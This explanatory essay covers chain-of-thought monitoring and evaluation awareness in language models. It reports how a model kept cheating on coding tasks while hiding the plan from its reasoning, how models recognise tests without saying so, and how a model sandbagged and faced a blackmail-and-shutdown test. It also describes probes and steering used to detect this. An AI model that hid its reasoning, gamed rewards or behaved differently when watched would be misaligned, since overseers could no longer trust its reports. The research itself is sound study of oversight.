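A language model writes its reasoning and its answer with the same network, which developers keep adjusting through training. If they reward reasoning that looks good, they may change the text without changing the behaviour they wanted it to reveal. By contrast, operators could have misread the misleading lamp at Three Mile Island for years without changing how it was wired. Researchers could also falsify a mode annunciation in a cockpit without affecting how the aircraft flew, because the display and the autopilot are separate enough.

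In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The plan to cheat often appeared in its written reasoning, so they penalised such reasoning during training. The stated plans largely disappeared, but the model went on cheating.

To see why this can happen, suppose that cheating earns 1 point, honest work earns 0.5 points on average, and a chain of thought that reveals cheating loses 0.8 points.

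| Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|
| Cheats, and the reasoning shows it | 0.2 |
| Works honestly | 0.5 |
| Cheats, and the reasoning doesn't show it | 1.0 |

The penalty makes honest work score higher than open cheating, as the developers intended. But cheating without mentioning it scores highest, so training will strengthen that behaviour if the model ever tries it. A developer who looked only at the reasoning would think the model had stopped cheating.

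Developers can avoid this direct pressure by hiding the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model during training, so that only the model's actions and answers affect the score. Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI aims to avoid applying strong optimisation pressure directly to chains of thought. A monitor can still read the text and report problems, as long as its reports don't count towards the score.

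Hiding the text doesn't remove all the pressure. Korbak and colleagues describe several indirect routes:

- Training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning, because the same network writes both.
- People who see the reasoning while rating answers may prefer answers with pleasant reasoning, and graders trained on their ratings will pass on the preference.
- Developers may use a monitor to find tasks on which models cheat and then repair those tasks. Over several rounds of training, the cheating that survives will be the kind the reasoning doesn't reveal.

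Length limits also favor shorter written reasoning. It is uncertain how much all this matters in practice. OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found no material decline, but cautioned that two runs are little evidence and that results might differ in much larger ones.

Training can also tie an answer more closely to its reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gave a model simple arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time, so the model could score about 75% by copying them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the answers came to depend more on the hint and less on the written reasoning. Modified training methods had the opposite effect. The result may not carry over to harder tasks, but it supports a reservation Korbak and colleagues have about their own advice, which is that a firm promise never to train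 the chain of thought could rule out methods that make models safer.

### What a summary of the reasoning adds and loses

Products can show users a model-written summary of the chain of thought instead of the text itself. A summary is easier to read, since raw reasoning can be long or so terse that it is mostly symbols. It also lets the company remove dangerous or embarrassing material without training the original text to look better. Korbak and colleagues think showing users the full chain of thought would let them report problems, but worry that it would also create legal and reputational pressure to train the text to look better. They don't recommend for or against showing it.

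Summarizing a model's reasoning can lose more information. If the reasoning mentions a decisive hint 70% of the time, and the summary keeps 60% of those mentions, users will see the hint in 42% of cases. When the summary doesn't mention a hint, users can't tell whether there was none, the model left it out of its reasoning, or the summary omitted it. A summary can also make muddled reasoning look orderly.

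Even so, a summary may give users more information than the answer does. Young found words referring to the hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released for download, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the models to select exactly one option, and a short answer leaves little room to explain. OpenAI found a similar difference when it asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. A monitor given only the reply improved less than one also given the reasoning behind it. Neither experiment tested the summaries that products display, so it is unknown how much of this extra information reaches users.

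Summaries also make it harder for outsiders to check a company's claims. Young could test 12 models because their reasoning was available, and Beam's developers chose GLM-5.3-Flash for comparison partly because it exposes its full chain of thought. An outsider who sees only summaries can still plant a hint and see whether the answer changes. But if the summary doesn't mention the hint, the outsider can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out.

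## Measurements of whether a model recognises a test without saying so

Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, but a model's written reasoning can look the same whether or not the model has recognised a test. If a model refuses dangerous requests only when it recognises a test, its refusals in tests are poor evidence of how it will treat the same requests from users.

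Sometimes a model mentions the test. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that Claude 3 Opus, while searching a text for information, remarked unprompted that one statement was out of place and was probably part of a test. Anthropic later omitted full results for three staged scenarios, including one about blackmail, from its report on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often mentioned being tested. In the passage that Willison quotes, the company adds that it expected high awareness even where the model did not mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) report in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on another leading model because the model mentioned tests too often.

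To find out whether a model recognises a test it doesn't mention, researchers have asked models directly, compared their answers with what they write unprompted, and measured their activations.

### Asking the model

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave leading models transcripts of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that the models scored about 0.83, against an upper bound of about 0.92 for people, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The features that gave tests away included technical terms from evaluation, tools for submitting an answer, and unusually formal exchanges.

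The result shows that models can pick up these cues when asked about them, but not that they do so unprompted. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the question is itself a sign of a test. Asking after the task avoids influencing the model's earlier behaviour, but Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that a model looking back over a conversation may put together cues that it had not combined at the time. It may also answer dishonestly.

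The UK AI Security Institute both asked two Claude models afterwards and counted their unprompted mentions. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, give the figures:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned being tested unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

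The answers to the direct question suggest that the newer model recognised tests more often than the older one, even though it mentioned them less often. They aren't conclusive, because a model that had become more likely to call any conversation a test would also score higher. Ruling this out requires asking the same question about real conversations.

### Counting mentions in the reasoning

Developers usually have a second model read the reasoning and flag any statement about being tested. Heidari and colleagues did this with six open-weight models. Each model answered each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changed its behaviour because of the test). For every model, at least 93.9% of the answers scored 0. The researchers had told the judge to choose the lower score when in doubt, so the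 scores may understate how much awareness the answers showed.

If a model clearly mentions that it may be in a test, that is fairly good evidence that it has at least considered the possibility. Silence is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, since the hint experiments showed that a model's reasoning can omit something that changed its answer. The rate of mentions is therefore best treated as a minimum estimate of how often the model considers that it may be in a test.

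Researchers disagree about how much a model's mentions of being tested affect its behaviour, and Donnelly and colleagues summarise both sides. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, adding or removing statements about being tested in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Another study found that models often behaved more safely when they mentioned tests. But when Amelie Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to the reasoning of open models, the answers changed little or not at all. The effect probably depends on the model and the task, so a developer can't assume that a test is either worthless or sound once a model recognises it.

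### How researchers build a probe

A probe for evaluation awareness starts from prompts that announce a test and prompts that announce ordinary use. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs, with wording such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" in one prompt and "You are talking to a real user" in the other. The researchers record the activations at one layer of the network, average them separately for the two kinds of prompt, and subtract:

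*v = mean(a in tests) − mean(a in use)*

The result, *v*, is a direction in activation space that points from "use" towards "test". To score a new prompt, the researchers multiply each of its activations by the matching number in *v* and add up the products (*s = a · v*). They then check whether test prompts not used to build the probe score higher than real requests.

Nguyen and colleagues built 480 such probes for Llama 3.3 70B, one for each of its 80 layers from each of six sets of training prompts. The probe they preferred scored 0.816 on a standard collection of test and real-use prompts. A random direction scored 0.517, the length of the prompt 0.584, and the number of special characters in it 0.598, so the probe detects more than length or punctuation. Its score is slightly inflated, however, because they used the same collection to choose the best layer.

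They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that other researchers had designed to catch models deceiving people. It classed all the prompts about insider trading as tests, and 94%, 81% and 37% of those in the other three sets. If the probe is right, many of these tests are easy to recognise.

Heidari and colleagues' probes also separated tests from real use, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. However, the correlation between probe scores for individual prompts and the models' mentions of tests never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no better than with a random direction. The models may have recognised tests without mentioning them, or the probes may have measured something else. Mentions were also so rare that even a good probe would have had trouble producing a strong correlation.

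### Recognising a test or recognising its format

Real test questions tend to look alike. Many are multiple choice, and few read like a message from someone who wants help. A probe could therefore separate them from everyday requests by format, which would make the probe another proxy indicator.

Devbunova tested this on a smaller Llama model by separating the format of a prompt from its purpose. Another model rewrote everyday requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, so that they looked like tests but weren't. The opening lines of dialogues from a comprehension test served as prompts that came from a test but didn't look like one. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that two probes classed as tests. The standard probe was trained only on ordinary test questions and ordinary requests, while the paired probe was trained on all four kinds.

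| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions in their usual format | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test prompts that read like conversation | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Everyday requests as users wrote them | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Everyday requests in a test format | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The standard probe had learned the format. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on its output.

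*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) may overstate the result when it describes paired training as recovering a genuine signal of context. Devbunova checked the paired probe on new prompts from the same four sources as the training prompts, so the probe may have learned to recognise the sources, for example from the style of the model that rewrote the requests. Neither probe classed any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two well-known collections of harmful requests, as a test. A convincing check would use test prompts and real requests in matching formats, from sources absent from the probe's training data.

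A probe's results can also depend on the wording of the prompts used to build it. For *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to announce ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. Across four models from one family, measured test awareness rose with model size for some pairs and fell for others. Three pairs that differed only in how they announced ordinary use gave correlations with model size of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82. Two published studies had disagreed about whether awareness rises with size, and Noël could reproduce either result by changing the wording.

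Only 0.8% of the variation in the scores came from differences between the models. Noël estimates that the reliability of a comparison between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, would approach only 0.02 with unlimited test questions but 0.54 with unlimited wordings.

Noël also found that a direction with no information about tests could reproduce much of the published scores. The standard collection makes this easy because its tests are artificial multiple-choice questions and its other prompts are real requests. Nguyen and colleagues used the same collection, but their random direction scored close to chance. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Noël followed studies that report the best layer's score and count a reversed direction as a success, which gives a meaningless direction many chances to score well.

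Noël criticises how researchers measure evaluation awareness but doesn't claim that models lack it. Random directions, matched formats and varied wordings can each rule out a particular false explanation, but a probe that passes all these checks may still track some other feature of tests that nobody has varied.

### Changing the activations

Even if a probe does detect that a model has recognised a test, the model may not use that information. To find out, researchers can change the activations while the model is working and see whether its behaviour changes. They add the probe's direction at some strength *α*, so that the activations *h* become

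*h′ = h + αv*.

A positive *α* pushes the model towards "test", and a negative one towards "use". Researchers call this steering. This is like forcing an autopilot into another mode to see whether the aircraft flies differently, except that *v* may also change things unrelated to the mode.

Nguyen and colleagues tested steering on Llama after instructing it to underperform. The model normally answered 58.6% of 1,000 questions about hazardous subjects correctly, but only 15.6% when the prompt told it to hide its ability. If it was hiding its ability because it recognised a test, steering it towards "use" should have restored the correct answers. Steering with the probes recovered less than 5% of the difference. Adding a sentence to the prompt about being in real use recovered 83%, raising accuracy to about 51%. The probe's direction therefore separated test prompts from use prompts but had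 little influence on this behaviour.

They also tried directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, which researchers then label. Features related to deception or testing recovered up to 25%, but one labelled as Japanese emoticons, included as an unrelated control, recovered almost 22%. The 25% is therefore not good evidence that awareness of the test was causing the poor answers.

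When Heidari and colleagues steered models towards "test", the judge's score for mentions of testing rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points. The models may have become more convinced that they were in a test, or words about testing may just have become more likely. A change in some other behaviour is better evidence that the models were more convinced, provided that steering in random directions at the same strength doesn't have the same effect. Very strong steering can also damage a model, and at some settings one of Heidari and colleagues' models returned empty answers.

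Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. According to a passage Zvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior", particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, but had limited effects on other tests.

Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Alternatively, suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious and cautious with a real criminal. Steering removes the suspicion in both cases, so it can't show which explanation is right. Measuring how often the suspicion appears in real attempts at misuse would help distinguish them.

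### Translating activations into English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic developed a natural language autoencoder, which, unlike a probe, doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. One model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second model receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Both are trained to reduce the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*. The reconstructions eventually captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

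Nobody can check the descriptions against what the activations mean, so researchers use closeness of reconstruction in place of a correct answer. This substitute is imperfect, and the descriptions often contain false details, such as the name of a historical source that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims which recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could read themselves, so it is unknown whether the same holds for claims about what the model has recognised.

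In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity for blackmail. In one run, the model declined to blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning did not mention suspecting a test, but the method's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, they took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as aware if any description referred to a test. In ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and in seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested. These seven are the clearest published cases of activations suggesting awareness when the text did not.

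Counting a response as aware if any one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test needs a control, because rare mistakes add up. If one description in 1,000 wrongly referred to a test, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of responses would be counted as aware by mistake. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran the method on 50 real coding sessions. It flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. A method that flagged 10% of ordinary sessions would still have about a one in nine chance of flagging two or fewer out of 50, so a rate only slightly above 5% on an evaluation is weak evidence that the model recognised the test.

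The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the text contained, mainly because the 50 points seldom fell on the short passage where the model mentioned the test. But descriptions taken right next to that passage didn't show awareness either.

Two further checks produced the expected changes. Steering Opus 4.6 towards "test" increased measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and steering it the other way reduced measured awareness. When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, although several differences were small enough to be chance. The rewriting sometimes also changed the format, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a chatty message from someone in a laboratory. Some of the drop could therefore be due to format, which also caused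 the errors of Devbunova's standard probe.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, which is a weaker claim than saying the English description of that state is right. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. A description can identify an activation without being a good account of what it contains.

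Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measurement for comparisons, not as an estimate of how strongly a model suspects a test. A developer could reasonably conclude from it that one version of an evaluation is harder to recognise than another, but not that the model recognised 20% of the tests.

Anthropic's later report on Claude Mythos Preview compared internal signs with the text turn by turn. hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that report, gives these shares of the turns in its behavioural tests:

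| Signs of awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear | 9.4% |
| In the activations only | 6.5% |
| In the text only | 0.8% |
| In both | 0.3% |

About 29% of transcripts had at least one turn with signs of awareness in the activations. This is much higher than the share of turns with such signs because a transcript can contain many turns.

Anyone relying on the text would have missed nearly all the turns with a clear internal sign. But the internal measurement also missed most of the turns in which the model mentioned a test, since 0.8% of turns showed awareness in the text alone and only 0.3% in both. It probably also misses some awareness that the model doesn't state. Anthropic judged the overall rate low enough that, together with other evidence, it had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system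 card* criticises the report on a later model more broadly, arguing that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that the models it uses as evaluators come largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Concepts that a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model can talk about only some of its internal representations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares this to how people can describe a plan or a mental image but not the processing that keeps them upright. The comparison comes from a theory of consciousness that Dehaene and Naccache discuss in their commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

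The researchers identify these representations with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The researchers average these tables over many texts to estimate which words an activation tends to make the model produce later. Bownds's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) describes the representations as concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", even if it never does.

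The lens could help detect unstated awareness of a test, because it might show "evaluation" among the concepts that a model is ready to mention but leaves out of its text. However, the lens is specifically for finding concepts that a model could put into words, so it might miss recognition of a test that affects behaviour through more automatic processing.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey tested whether models can report their own internal states when asked. Usually nobody can check such a report, so Lindsey added the activation pattern for a known concept, such as loudness, to the model's activations and then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Because he knew which concept he had added, he could check the model's answer. According to mez-coder's summary of the paper, the strongest model detected and named the concept in about 20%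 of trials.

In follow-up work on open models, Macar and colleagues found modest detection rates and no false alarms. Models that had not yet been trained as assistants lacked the ability. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that models could often detect that something was wrong but not identify what. The models then tended to name a common, concrete concept that nobody had added.

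It isn't clear that these results carry over to evaluation awareness, because Lindsey disturbed the model from outside, whereas a model recognises a test through its ordinary reading of the prompt. If they do carry over, a model's report that something is unusual should be taken seriously, but its explanation should be given less weight. A denial would be weak evidence that nothing is unusual, since models miss most of the added concepts.

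### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Engineers can check a mode annunciation against the autopilot's design, but nobody can look up whether a language model recognised a particular prompt as a test. Knowing whether the prompt came from a test isn't enough, because a model can mistake a test for a real request and vice versa.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a known answer by training a model to signal when it judges that it is being tested. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on more than 160,000 invented documents about a fictional company whose models add the sign "§" to an answer whenever they judge that someone is testing them. They then trained it to stop discussing tests or the sign in its reasoning. In the main experiments, each prompt began with a line identifying the model as one of the company's.

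The model's use of the sign depended strongly on what the prompt said about testing. On HarmBench, the model added it to 5.0% of answers normally and to 94.3% when told it was being evaluated. When told it was not being evaluated, it used the sign in less than 1% of answers on every set of prompts tested. Donnelly and colleagues also checked whether existing methods could predict the sign from activations recorded before the model wrote it. They built all the methods on the original model so that none could learn what "§" meant.

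The table gives the scores for the best version of each method, measured just before the model began reasoning. Activation oracles are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| Prompts | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
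| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.517 |

None of the methods did much better than guessing on Triggers, one of two collections made for studying evaluation awareness, and the probe failed on both. The high scores for BBH are less impressive because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.973. The table shows the best of several versions, so a developer who had to choose one in advance would probably do worse.

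These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a probe to decide whether a model recognised a particular test, but they don't show that all the internal measurements are wrong. The experiment used one model, whose additional training may have altered the activations that the methods measure, and it didn't include natural language autoencoders. A method that is too unreliable for single prompts can also still detect a difference between two large groups of prompts.

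The "§" sign may also be unreliable. It appeared mainly with prompts that looked like exam questions, and hardly ever with those in which the original model suspected that someone was testing its conduct, the kind of awareness that matters most for safety. In one set of tests of the model as an agent with tools, it used the sign in only 0.4% of cases, even when told that it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar format. In such tests, a missing "§" is no evidence that the model failed to recognise the test, so if a probe's result conflicts with the sign, the probe's result might be correct.
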